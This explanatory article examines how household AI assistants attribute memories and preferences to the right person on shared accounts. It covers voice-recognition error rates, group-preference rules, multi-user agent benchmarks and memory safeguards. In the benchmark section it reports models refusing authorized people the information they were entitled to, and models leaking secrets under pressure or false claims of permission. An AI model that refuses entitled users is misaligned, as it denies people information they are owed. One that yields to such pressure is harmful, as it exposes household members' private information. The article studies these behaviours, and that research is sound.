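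Adding the account holder's name to every note could make misattribution worse. Tom's name would also be attached to his daughter's remarks, and agents in So and colleagues' tests often trusted a wrong name. Those tests involved passwords, and nobody has tried the same comparison with diets or hobbies on a family account.

Borrowed accounts are a particular worry because they can easily recreate the conditions that led to the most misuse in the stress test. Suppose Tom's brother uses Tom's account for the first time to order dinner. The memory store contains nothing about the brother's tastes, and its only note on food is that the user loves very spicy curry. Because Tom's name isn't in the note, the assistant has little reason to doubt that "the user" is the person now typing.

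## Does recognising a voice or choosing a profile solve the problem?

Choosing a profile or recognizing a voice can stop an assistant from mistaking Tom's brother for Tom. But profiles work only if people remember to switch, and voice recognition makes too many mistakes on real recordings to be a household's only way of keeping each person's private memories separate. Neither helps when the assistant identifies the speaker correctly but links a remark to the wrong person, as with Tom's remark about his wife's diet.

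### Choosing a profile

A profile picker is a screen that lists the people who use an account, like the one many streaming apps show when they open. The user taps a name, and the service records all activity under that name until somebody taps another. A picker needs no biometric data, and if everyone used it correctly, there would be no doubt about who was present.

People skip choosing a profile because switching takes effort now, while the benefit comes later and often goes to somebody else. If Tom's daughter asks one question from his profile, she still gets her answer, but the assistant saves a misleading note about Tom. A child may even prefer a parent's profile if their own has restrictions. The studies of streaming and shared computers found that people lend out profiles and settle for a common one to avoid switching.

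A profile picker can also cause many mistakes in a row. If nobody switches profiles after Tom has used the tablet, a whole evening of his daughter's requests goes into his record. A kitchen speaker has no screen for a picker, which is one reason companies turned to voice recognition.

### How software recognizes a voice

Speaker identification means deciding which known person is talking by the sound of their voice. It begins with enrolment, when each person records a few phrases. A neural network turns each recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds and depends as little as possible on the words. The network has learned from many speakers to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people.

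When somebody makes a request, the software computes a new voiceprint and compares it with the enrolled ones, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two voiceprints, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Identical voiceprints score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The software picks the person with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source home assistant that works this way. The assistant can store several samples of each person's voice and use whichever is closest, and it labels anyone who scores below the threshold a guest.

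Suppose the threshold is 0.5. On a normal day, Tom's voice scores 0.62 against his own voiceprint, 0.30 against his wife's and 0.25 against his daughter's, so the software recognizes him. When he has a cold, he scores only 0.46 against his own, and the software treats him as a guest. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix that, but his brother, who has never enrolled, scores 0.43 against Tom's voiceprint and would get Tom's calendar.

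Any threshold involves this trade-off between accepting the wrong person and rejecting the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, measured it on recordings of 373 real people, 118 of whom returned about a year later. They used each person's earliest recording as the enrolled voiceprint and set the threshold so that about 2% of other people's recordings would pass. They then checked how often two networks, the established ECAPA-TDNN and the stronger ReDimNet2-B6, rejected the right person.

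| Time since enrolment | Right person rejected (ECAPA-TDNN) | Right person rejected (ReDimNet2-B6) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 29.8% | 5.2% |
| 60 to 100 days | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| About a year | 55.5% | 13.0% |

The better network made far fewer mistakes, but its rejection rate still more than doubled within a year. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, rose from 3.3% to 6.4% over the year.

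These figures may be worse than a product's because the software enrolled each person from only one recording, and some people were hoarse, sleepy or in a different room. When Zhang and colleagues kept only ordinary recordings made in bedrooms, ECAPA-TDNN still rejected the right person 16% of the time within a day and 30% after two to three months, so changing conditions explain only part of the problem.

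Enrolling more people makes the assistant more likely to mistake a guest for one of them. If each voiceprint has a 2% chance of wrongly matching a guest and the errors are independent, the chance that a guest matches at least one of six enrolled people is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

### How mistakes build up in a profile

Suppose Tom makes 300 requests to the kitchen speaker in a year, his wife makes 200 and his daughter makes 100. The software fails to identify who is speaking in 5% of each person's requests and attributes another 2% to the wrong family member, split equally between the other two.

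| Profile | Own requests | Other people's requests | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 279 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Wife | 186 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Daughter | 93 | 5 | 5.1% |

The daughter's profile is the least accurate, although the software misidentifies her voice no more often than anyone else's. She uses the speaker least, so her parents' misattributed requests make up a larger share of her profile. Recognition still helps her a great deal, because 83% of the requests in a single pooled profile would be other people's.

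At a constant error rate, the share of wrong entries stays the same, but their number keeps growing. After her parents have made a total of 100 requests, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one has been saved to her profile by mistake. Even one wrong entry about an allergy may cause trouble, because the assistant can retrieve it repeatedly. Real errors probably come in clusters, for example during a week when her mother has a cold.

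The assistant does not attribute the other 30 requests to anyone. If it discards them, it loses a little information, but if it opens a new profile for every unfamiliar voice, it could end up with several profiles for Tom.

### What the Adaptive Friend Agent showed

In *AFA* (April 2026), Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues presented a prototype called the Adaptive Friend Agent, which uses the speaker's voice to choose between separate memories. Their main test measured how much separate memories help if the system always knows who is speaking. GPT-4o answered questions from 15 pairs of invented users, with the two users in each pair taking turns to ask ten questions each.

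The baseline model saw both users' past conversations mixed together and had no profile of either. The other versions received the right user's profile and history. The researchers counted 35.7% of the baseline's replies as correctly attributed, compared with 60.3% with a fixed profile and 61.3% with a profile that the system updated after every turn.

To score a reply, software converted it into a list of numbers and measured its cosine similarity to each user's profile. Questions about cooking produce replies that resemble a cook's profile whoever asks, so the researchers subtracted the similarity of a reference reply to the same question:

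lift = similarity of the reply to a profile − similarity of the reference reply to that profile

A reply counted as correct if its lift was higher for the person who asked than for the other user, which would happen half the time by chance.

Suppose the reference reply has a similarity of 0.40 to the right profile and 0.25 to the wrong one. A new reply with similarities of 0.38 and 0.20 has lifts of −0.02 and −0.05, so it counts as correct. A bland reply with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 has lifts of −0.10 and −0.05, so it counts as wrong, even though it is closer to the right profile than to the wrong one.

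The test assumed perfect voice recognition, so misheard voices can't explain the 39% of replies that still failed. The scoring method probably explains many of them. A language model wrote the reference replies with the right user's profile in its prompt, so they were already personalized. A new reply counted as correct only if it leaned towards the right user more than the reference did, so a reply identical to the reference would fail. Some questions also have much the same answer whoever asks.

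The same feature of the measure makes the baseline score of 35.7% hard to interpret. Al-Ratrout and colleagues take this below-chance score as evidence that replies drifted towards the wrong person, but bland replies would also push it below 50%. Some replies did drift, as when a rock fan who asked about clothes got a suggestion of pastel hair colours from the other user's chat about dyeing hair for Easter. The baseline lacked both profiles and separate histories, so the gain of about 25 percentage points combines the effect of having a profile with the effect of choosing the right one.

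Two people also rated 50 replies for personalization on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which version had produced each one. They gave an average of 3.70 to replies produced with separate, updated profiles and 2.32 to those produced without them. However, the system needed a good profile to start with. When it had to build one from conversation alone, it attributed only 41% of replies correctly after 20 turns.

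The voice test was separate and much easier. The software enrolled five synthetic voices and then identified all 50 new clips correctly. With only 50 clips, the true error rate for those voices could still be as high as about 6%, and the test included no unenrolled voices. Synthetic clips also vary less than real speech. Their average similarity to the right voiceprint was 0.858, compared with 0.538 within a day for the real people in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used the same type of network. Part of that gap may come from enrolling each synthetic voice with five clips instead of one.

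### Building records without enrolment

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 paper also tests a system that nobody has to enrol in. The system creates a record for the first voice. It then matches each later remark to the most similar record if the similarity score reaches 0.489, and otherwise starts a new one. It can therefore split one person's memories across several records or mix two people's memories in one.

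They tested it on ten long written conversations between two people, each read aloud by three different pairs of synthetic voices, for 60 speakers in all. They also added simulated noise and changes of room and microphone. The system then answered 4,113 spoken questions such as "Where did I go on holiday?", searching only the record that matched the questioner's voice. The results below are for the noisy recordings.

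| How the stored voiceprint changes | Records for 60 speakers | Right record and right answer | Wrong person's record opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 410 | 60.2% | 1 |
| Averages in every match | 216 | 70.2% | 115 |
| Averages in only strong matches | 224 | 71.8% | 0 |
| Keeps every matching recording | 154 | 72.4% | 116 |

With voiceprints that never changed, the system created almost seven records per speaker, so it often searched only a fragment of someone's history. Searching these separate records answered 60% of the questions correctly, while searching everyone's memories together would have answered 69%. Keeping every matching recording gave the most correct answers, so a company that measured only correct answers would choose that version, but it also opened somebody else's memories 116 times.

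Averaging every match into a voiceprint is risky because one wrong match makes the next more likely. If the software mistakes Tom's brother for Tom, Tom's voiceprint moves towards his brother's. Requiring a score of at least 0.58 before changing the voiceprint prevented this in the test. The system could still attribute a remark to Tom based on a weaker match, so its memory of Tom could contain his brother's words even if his voiceprint stayed the same.

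The method did much worse on real voices. Zhang and colleagues tested it with recordings of two to four people made under deliberately difficult conditions, such as a year's gap, an unfamiliar room or a hoarse voice. When the system matched a recording to an existing record, it chose the right person 66% of the time if it kept only the first voiceprint and 53% if it kept them all. These are averages over hard cases with the weaker network, but they show that the clean results on synthetic voices are a poor guide to how well the method would work in a kitchen.

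### What home assistants offer

Apple's HomeView, a smart display that went on sale on 13 November 2026, recognizes up to six people by face or voice and switches to each person's own screen, so nobody has to choose a profile. Blake (2026) reports in *Apple’s New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer to Recognize* that it recognizes only people who have registered a compatible iPhone or iPad, which must also be on the home Wi-Fi and recently unlocked.

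The phone makes some mistakes much less likely. If Tom is at work with his phone, HomeView shouldn't mistake his brother for him, however alike they sound. If Tom is upstairs, his phone meets the conditions, so the display depends on recognition again. *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple representatives said they presume a home is a safe place. That seems reasonable when the concern is burglars, but the people most likely to see each other's messages by mistake live in the home. *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes* (Chawake, 2026) reports that the display locks a profile after three attempts with a fake face, which might deter a curious sibling.

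According to Apple's announcement, people without a compatible device can still talk with Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, and ask it for general information or music. Guests can also use shared photo albums and music, while personal content stays private. This keeps personal information from people the system doesn't recognize, but a mistaken match could still reveal it. Conversations on HomeView continue in the Siri app on a user's other devices, so a misattributed one might appear in the wrong person's history, where that person could notice it.

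Apple's new HomePod mini 2 speaker has no camera. Jadhav (2026), in *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI*, reports that it can tell up to six users apart and connect a request to the messages, calendar, reminders and music preferences of the person who made it. Pandey (2026), in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, reports that Siri AI reached the device only as a beta at the start of December, with a wider release due that month.

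Google and Amazon have offered features that tell users apart by voice since 2017. Google's Voice Match links a recognized voice to personal results such as calendar entries. Alexa+ uses voice recognition to choose music but not to restrict who can hear saved notes, so a guest it doesn't recognize could still hear a family member's note. None of the three companies' features has a published rate of attribution errors in real homes, so the research prototypes are the best available guide.

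### Children, relatives and crowded kitchens

Family members are probably harder to tell apart than the speakers in these tests. Zhang and colleagues chose synthetic voices that sounded different, but sisters or a father and son may sound alike. A threshold that lets through 2% of strangers could let through a much larger share of close relatives.

A child's voice also changes as the child grows, so an enrolled voiceprint may go out of date faster than an adult's. Updating it with requests that closely match it should help, as long as the child uses the speaker often enough that their voice changes little between requests. Children are also less likely to own a recent phone, and HomeView would treat a daughter without one much like a guest. Her requests would stay out of her father's profile, but she would get no personalization of her own.

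Short requests give the software less speech to analyse. In the noisy version of the synthetic test, the system that averaged in only strong matches correctly handled 99% of remarks lasting at least two seconds, but 77% of those lasting between one and two seconds, about the time it takes to say "Play my playlist".

When several people talk, the software first has to divide the recording by speaker, a step called diarization. *Your Home Remembers* (Sant, Luque and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that records household conversations and answers questions about them. It divides long recordings into chunks and labels the speakers in each one separately, so the same person can be speaker 1 in one chunk and speaker 2 in the next. A language model then matches the labels across chunks using clues in what people say, such as someone giving their name. If nobody does, the model may have little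 evidence for matching them.

Grouping remarks this way can also spread a mistake, because one wrong decision about a group misattributes every remark in it. When Zhang and colleagues added diarization to the version that had never opened the wrong record, it produced only 67 records for the 60 speakers on clean recordings, but it opened the wrong person's record 272 times. Their recordings didn't include people talking over each other, which would be harder still.

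### When nobody speaks

Typed chats have no voice to recognize. Homebot separates their histories by app and chat, so a private chat's history is tied to the account that sent the messages, and everyone in a group chat shares one history. A phone can check a face or fingerprint when someone unlocks it, but that doesn't help if Tom unlocks his and hands it to his daughter.

Separate accounts would help most with typed chats, though cost and age limits discourage them. Without them, the service has to rely on people choosing a profile or saying who they are, or try to infer who is typing from what they write, with the weaknesses described earlier.

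### The objection from biometric privacy

Software normally has to compute a guest's voiceprint to find out that the guest isn't enrolled. Guests may not know this is happening, and unlike a password, a voice is hard to change if the data leaks. Forkast's *Apple’s Home Hub and the ambient biometric trap*, written before HomeView's launch, argues that recognizing people in a shared home exposes Apple to the same legal trouble as the "Familiar Face" features of Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest cameras. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect a voiceprint or face scan, which is difficult when the person is a visiting neighbour.

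The objection is much stronger against some designs than others. Homebot compares a guest's voice with the enrolled samples and labels it "guest". The Adaptive Friend Agent and Zhang and colleagues' system start a record for each new voice, so they could recognise the neighbour on a second visit without the neighbour's consent. Zhang and colleagues warn that giving someone an anonymous identifier doesn't make their voice anonymous, and that linking voices over long periods could enable surveillance. They also point out that deletion may be incomplete if one person's data is split across several records.

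Voice recognition can also protect privacy by keeping Tom's messages from his brother. That justifies asking household members whether they want to enrol, but not storing the voices of people who haven't been asked, since the assistant can give them general answers without remembering them. Comparing voices on the device and deleting a guest's voiceprint right after would remove much of the risk. Apple links requests to the HomePod mini to a random identifier instead of the user's Apple Account. This limits what the company learns, but it wouldn't stop the speaker from reading Tom's messages to the wrong person.

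## When several people use one assistant together, whose wishes should it follow?

Suppose the kitchen speaker always recognizes Tom, his wife and their daughter, and keeps an accurate record of what each likes. It still has to suggest one film for Saturday night. Research on group recommendation has dealt with this kind of choice since the 1990s. Its methods combine each person's separate ratings by a deliberately chosen rule, whereas merging everyone's data produces an accidental vote count.

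### Four ways to choose a film

Suppose the family has rated four films from 1 to 10.

| Film | Tom | Wife | Daughter | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Adventure | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Documentary | 7 | 10 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Cartoon | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5.7 | 3 |

The assistant would pick the thriller under average satisfaction and the adventure under least misery, which judges each film by its lowest rating. If the family takes turns and the daughter goes first, they watch the cartoon. The assistant could also offer a list with one place reserved for each person's favourite, which would contain the thriller, the documentary and the cartoon. A list of the three films with the highest averages would leave out the cartoon. The family would still have to choose one film from either list.

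Each rule has a weakness. Averaging can let the same person lose every week. Least misery lets any one person's dislike rule out a film that the others love. Taking turns divides the choices equally, but not necessarily the enjoyment. After three nights of turns, the daughter's ratings of the films they watched total 13, compared with 20 for Tom and 23 for his wife, because her parents mostly like each other's choices. Three nights of least misery (the adventure, the cartoon and the thriller) would give each of them a total of 19.

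These totals assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's. In *Group modeling*, a 2004 paper on television for groups, Masthoff points out that a 7 from someone who is always negative may be higher praise than a 9 from someone who likes everything. The difference between a 9 and a 10 may also be larger than between a 6 and a 7.

Masthoff describes a compromise called average without misery, which removes anything that someone rates below a threshold and then picks the remaining option with the highest average rating. With a threshold of 3, it removes the thriller and the documentary and picks the adventure. MusicFX, a system that chose the music in a company gym, used a version of this rule. The rule would also exclude the peanut dish for the family with the allergic child.

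The right rule also depends on the decision. If one partner wants the heating at 18 degrees and the other wants it at 22, both may be comfortable at 20, while taking turns would usually leave one of them uncomfortable. A family choosing between a thriller and a cartoon has no halfway option, but they can watch one this week and the other next week.

### What people do and what they call fair

Masthoff asked 39 students which clips three imaginary people should watch together. The students used strategies known as averaging, least misery and average without misery, and they cared about fairness and about sparing any one person a bad time.

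Real households seem less concerned with avoiding any one member's displeasure. Chaney, Gartrell and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing Patterns*, analyzed about 280,000 occasions in June 2012 when members of American households watched television together. They estimated each person's tastes from what that person watched alone, then used these estimates to predict what the group would watch. Going by the keenest member gave an AUC of 0.830, averaging everyone's preferences gave 0.826, and going by the least keen member ("least misery") gave 0.797. One explanation they suggest is that people take turns getting their way.

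The viewing data showed no obvious sign that either the man or the woman dominated in couples. When an adult and a child watched together and neither was very interested, a small rise in the child's interest affected the choice more than the same rise in the adult's. Masthoff, however, mentions research in which the oldest male present most often held the remote control. Both findings could be true, since the person holding the remote may choose what somebody else wants. The viewing data leaves out anyone who disliked the choice and went to another room.

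People judge the keenest-member rule less favorably when they look at it from outside the group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), 284 people rated restaurant recommendations for fictitious groups of five. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average fairness score was 0.61 for taking turns, 0.51 for the highest total, 0.48 for least misery and 0.20 for the keenest-member rule, which follows the highest single rating.

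Those differences were too small to establish that one rule is fairest overall, but the scores depended on how a group's tastes were divided. Waterschoot and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict such judgments and choose a rule for each group. Its choices scored 0.82 for fairness, and in groups split into two camps, people rated them significantly fairer than choosing the option with the highest total. However, the participants didn't have to eat at the restaurants, and a real family member whose preferences keep losing out may feel differently.

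### Who chooses the rule?

Current chatbots usually recommend one option without mentioning that there is a choice of rule for combining people's preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total differed from the one chosen by the "least misery" rule, which picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models went straight to a single recommendation in 93% to 98% of cases.

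In one case, the user rated option C at 1 and the other person rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. C has the higher total (10 against 8), and D has the higher minimum (4 against 1). When the user let the models decide, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D. All the models applied either rule correctly when told which to use, so they differed in judgment, not arithmetic. Repeating the same prompt also changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

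When the user told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's wishes, the models instead almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to choose an approach. When both people had the same favourite, the models mostly still recommended it. This is an easy and effective fix, but it lets whoever is typing choose the rule. If Tom is the user, the assistant asks him whether his daughter's dislike of the thriller should count.

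Once a household has chosen a rule, ordinary software can apply it. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* that small language models began to make more mistakes with these rules when a prompt contained more than 100 ratings. A family of four would produce 120 ratings if each person rated 30 recipes.

### One agent, several principals

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. Developers train most assistants to serve one principal at a time, and the usual chat format has a single "user" role even when several people are talking. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the task of an agent with several principals as

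max Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), where a must belong to F

Here, a is the agent's action, and Uᵢ is how well the action serves person i, given that person's private information, Cᵢ, and level of authority, pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is person i's priority. F is the set of permitted actions, which excludes any that follow a junior person's request over a senior person's conflicting one or reveal private information to someone without permission.

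For the family film, equal weights and no restrictions give the average rule. Giving Tom all the weight makes him a dictator. No fixed set of weights reproduces least misery in every case, but a household could use F to forbid any film that somebody rates below 3. The formula doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them is the hard part at home.

Yang and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark, Muses-Bench, with three kinds of office scenario.

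- In the first, between two and ten people give the agent instructions, some of which conflict. A chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. The agent must choose the valid instructions according to the company's goal and each person's rank. A separate set of scenarios checks whether it carries out instructions correctly.
- In the second, the agent guards a confidential resource. It must give the contents to the people on a list and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role.
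- In the third, the agent has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. In half the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the 26 models, with the range for all of them.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Serving authorized people | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
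| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| All 26 models | 14.8–97.3 | 29.8–93.4 | 77.3–100 | 54.9–97.5 | 22.9–80.1 |

The best models were good at working out whose instruction took priority, but conflicting requests still made them less accurate at following instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 with compatible requests to 86.8 with conflicting ones.

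An assistant can also score high on privacy while refusing people who are entitled to the information. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed the secret, but it gave authorized people what they asked for only 60% of the time. At home, an assistant like that might keep a wife's medical appointment from her husband but also refuse to tell her about it. Privacy scores tended to fall as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Children may well be as persistent as the simulated attackers, and they may also falsely claim permission by saying "Mum said I could."

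Arranging meetings was the hardest task, and a further test suggests that much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of separate people. When the researchers gave four models the same calendars but had a single organizer speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Having fewer speakers didn't always help, though. GPT-5.2 leaked secrets in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also present.

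The researchers also tested whether job titles affected the models. They gave top authority to junior staff and told four models that authority came from responsibility for the task. Three models followed the stated ranking as accurately as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. Family roles such as father, mother and grandparent might affect a model in a similar way, but the researchers didn't test that.

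The benchmark was easier than a home because every message came with the sender's name, and the agent knew in advance who outranked whom or who had permission. The results show how well a model can follow a policy it is given, but they don't show whether it can find a fair one.

### Enforcing the policy with software

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, June 2026) argues that permissions and priorities shouldn't depend on a language model's judgment. Its system surrounds the model with four components. Suppose Tom's wife has told the assistant that she is buying him a red bicycle, and Tom asks what he is getting for his birthday. By the paper's argument, the model shouldn't be left to judge whether Tom is allowed to know.

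1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary software, looks up what each person may see and records that Tom may not see the present.
2. The Mediator, a language model, plans a response for each person. For Tom, it plans a polite refusal and an offer of other help.
3. A separate Worker writes each person's reply without seeing the other people's conversations.
4. The ComplianceChecker, again ordinary software, searches the reply to Tom for protected words such as "red bicycle". If it finds them, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

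Fan and colleagues tested this on two of the three Muses-Bench tasks, leaving out meetings. The baseline was the same model without the extra components.

| Model | Privacy | Serving authorized people | Carrying out conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 93% → 100% | 60% → 99% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 100% → 100% | 72% → 99% | 85% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 100% | 70% → 99% | 58% → 92% |
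| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% → 100% | 26% → 59% | 31% → 78% |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the ComplianceChecker searches for the same protected words that the benchmark uses to detect a leak. A reply that used "something with two wheels" in place of a protected word would pass both checks. Before this final check, DeepSeek's replies still leaked at about the baseline rate. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that word matching can miss a disguised secret.

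The gains in helpfulness are more convincing. The final check never blocked a reply to an authorized person, and it can't be why the models served authorized people more often. Separate conversations probably made the models less likely to treat legitimate requests as suspicious. With DeepSeek, the system used about five times as many tokens as the baseline but finished 11% sooner because the Workers ran in parallel.

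This approach would suit a household that has already agreed on its rules. It can stop Tom from finding out about the bicycle, but somebody must first tell the Gatekeeper that the present is a secret and that it belongs to his wife.

### Who has authority at home?

Yang and colleagues call their office hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that authority in a real system should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest a decision. In a family, several people may have a reasonable claim to decide.

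The person who pays has a strong claim to control spending. If the assistant can order groceries, the payer should be able to set a limit. But paying for the subscription doesn't make the payer's taste in films count for more than anyone else's, and when people split the bill, payment gives them equal claims.

A device's owner can reasonably decide what it connects to. The owner's right to decide is weaker for a speaker in a shared kitchen than for one in the owner's bedroom, because the decision also affects everyone else who uses the kitchen.

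The simplest option is to obey whoever is speaking, which works well for a timer or a song. But with a thermostat, each new request overrides the last. If Tom sets it to 18 degrees and his wife sets it to 22, the temperature depends on who is home more or is more willing to argue.

Parents have authority that other members of a household lack, such as setting a nine-year-old's bedtime or blocking purchases, but authority over a child is a poor guide to how much the child's wishes should count. A parent can make the rules and still want the child to pick the film. Masthoff describes INTRIGUE, a guide for groups of tourists, which gave children and disabled people extra weight when choosing places to visit. The right to set a bedtime also doesn't give a parent an equally good claim to read a sixteen-year-old's questions about contraception.

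When a decision mainly concerns one person's body, private information or a message sent in their name, that person has the best claim to decide. For example, other users' preferences shouldn't override someone's allergy. This principle is less useful for shared decisions such as heating, which affects everyone in the house, including a baby who can't express a preference.

An assistant could instead learn whose wishes usually prevail, but it would learn the household's balance of power along with its tastes. If Tom has always chosen the film, the assistant may accurately predict that the family will watch the thriller, but suggesting it every Saturday would help Tom keep getting his way. Chaney and colleagues' results may help predict what people will watch together, but they can't show that everyone had a fair say.

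### Should the account holder decide?

Letting the account holder decide has good practical arguments behind it. The service already has that person's name on record, so it doesn't have to recognize a voice or infer family relationships. The account holder also accepted the terms, usually pays the bill and may have to deal with an unwanted purchase. A fixed decision-maker is more predictable than a model that may give a different answer when someone repeats the question. Account holders who don't want to make every decision can delegate some, for example by letting the children choose the music.

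The case against favouring the account holder is that they may simply be the person who set up the speaker, which is a weak reason to let Tom control the heating from work while his wife is cold at home. A flatmate who dislikes the arrangement might buy another speaker, but a child or a financially dependent partner has much less choice. The account holder may also be able to read what other people have said. Having his name on the bill doesn't give a husband the right to read his wife's conversations, and if she wants advice about leaving him, she needs to know whether he can.

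The rule also fails on a shared login, where it lets whoever is typing decide, which it was supposed to prevent.

It therefore makes more sense to limit the account holder's authority to the account itself, including spending limits, connected devices and who may use it. Each person should control their own private information, with exceptions for young children. For shared choices, the household can pick a rule and change it later. If it hasn't picked one, the assistant can point out that the thriller has the highest average but the daughter would hate it, and ask everyone in the room what they would prefer. Asking would be tiresome before every song, but it is worth the trouble for a film and even more so for a holiday.

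## Which safeguards keep a learned preference attached to the right person?

An assistant can mix people up when it hears a remark, saves it, retrieves it or acts on it, and no single safeguard covers all four stages. Early safeguards keep misattributed notes out of memory, while later ones limit the damage from those that get in. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually extra questions for the user or less personalization.

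### Before the assistant saves a note

The most direct safeguard is for the assistant to ask who is typing. If chatbot conversations are like search sessions, nearly all of which involved only one person each, asking once per conversation should be enough. Even that would annoy someone who wants a quick answer, so the assistant might ask only when something suggests a new user, such as a sudden change in spelling or subject.

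An assistant could also save only what people explicitly ask it to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a feature that lets users type in a fact or tell Gemini to remember it. Users had requested only about 4% of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues audited, so saving only requested memories would have excluded the rest, including useful ones. It also wouldn't make the remaining memories more reliable. If Tom's daughter types "remember that I'm vegetarian" on his account, the assistant will still record that Tom is vegetarian.

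One safeguard is to have users approve what the assistant remembers. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users about memory in chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. Several wanted to decide what the assistant kept, and one wanted to approve each note the assistant drafted. The researchers suggest holding new notes as "pending" until the user accepts, edits or rejects them. On a shared account, the person who typed a remark would then see the resulting note while they still remembered what they meant.

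The researchers warn that more control also takes more effort, and that people tire of making privacy decisions. Approving short notes might be manageable, since people with at least one memory averaged about 32 in Dash and colleagues' audit. A summary that the assistant continually rewrites would be much harder to approve.

Some interviewees didn't understand that the assistant could remember things after a conversation ended. One had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it. People who think the assistant forgets each chat have no reason to mention that they have borrowed the account. The interviewees were 19 to 27 years old and well educated, so the confusion may be greater among other users.

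Claude leaves some subjects, including health, religion and politics, out of memory unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026). Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something on one of these topics. The default protects people who share an account from each other, but it also excludes allergies, which are among the facts most worth remembering. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what people might want to include.

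An assistant could also save nothing when it is unsure who is typing or when the user seems upset. There is little direct evidence on how well this would work, but it would have kept "Stop suggesting I see friends" out of the woman's permanent record. This rule could also lose a lasting fact that someone mentions while upset, such as a new diagnosis. A less strict version would hold the note temporarily and save it only if the same preference came up again on a calmer day. Both versions require the software to infer users' emotions, which some users would object to.

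### What a note should record

A careful record of Tom's remark about his vegetarian wife would name both of them. It might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Is vegetarian |
| About | Tom's wife |
| Said by | Tom |
| How the assistant knew | Tom's profile, opened with his fingerprint |
| Applies when | She is eating |
| Check again after | One year |
| Source | Chat about Saturday's dinner |

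Ordinary software should fill in the speaker's name from a profile, a login or a voice match. In So and colleagues' experiments with passwords, naming the owner almost eliminated misuse, but a wrong name removed much of the benefit. On a shared login, the account name shows only that somebody had the password, so the software should label the speaker "unknown" unless it has better evidence.

The "about" field depends on what the sentence means, so it can't come from a login. A language model has to fill it in and will sometimes get it wrong. Keeping the two fields separate at least prevents an error in one from corrupting the other. It also lets the assistant find everything Tom has said about his wife without treating any of it as a fact about Tom.

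Recording the situation in which someone expressed a preference stops the assistant from applying it to the rest of their life, but the assistant then has fewer examples to learn from in each situation.

Expiry dates are useful for preferences that may not last. One interviewee asked for a "timed deletion function", and another wanted recent memories kept apart from long-term ones. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. In June, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that ChatGPT could now update memories as time passed.

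A wish to avoid friends might expire after a week unless the user repeats it. A note about an allergy shouldn't expire automatically, so the assistant should ask whether it still applies. The system also has to remove expired notes from the store that the assistant searches. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that most systems "forget" by giving old notes a lower priority, so the right search can still bring them back.

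### Separate stores and a common one

Once notes have owners, software can limit its search to those that belong to the person asking. This happens before the model sees anything, so the model can't misuse notes it never receives. But the method depends on correctly identifying who is asking, and each person has to tell the assistant the same household facts separately.

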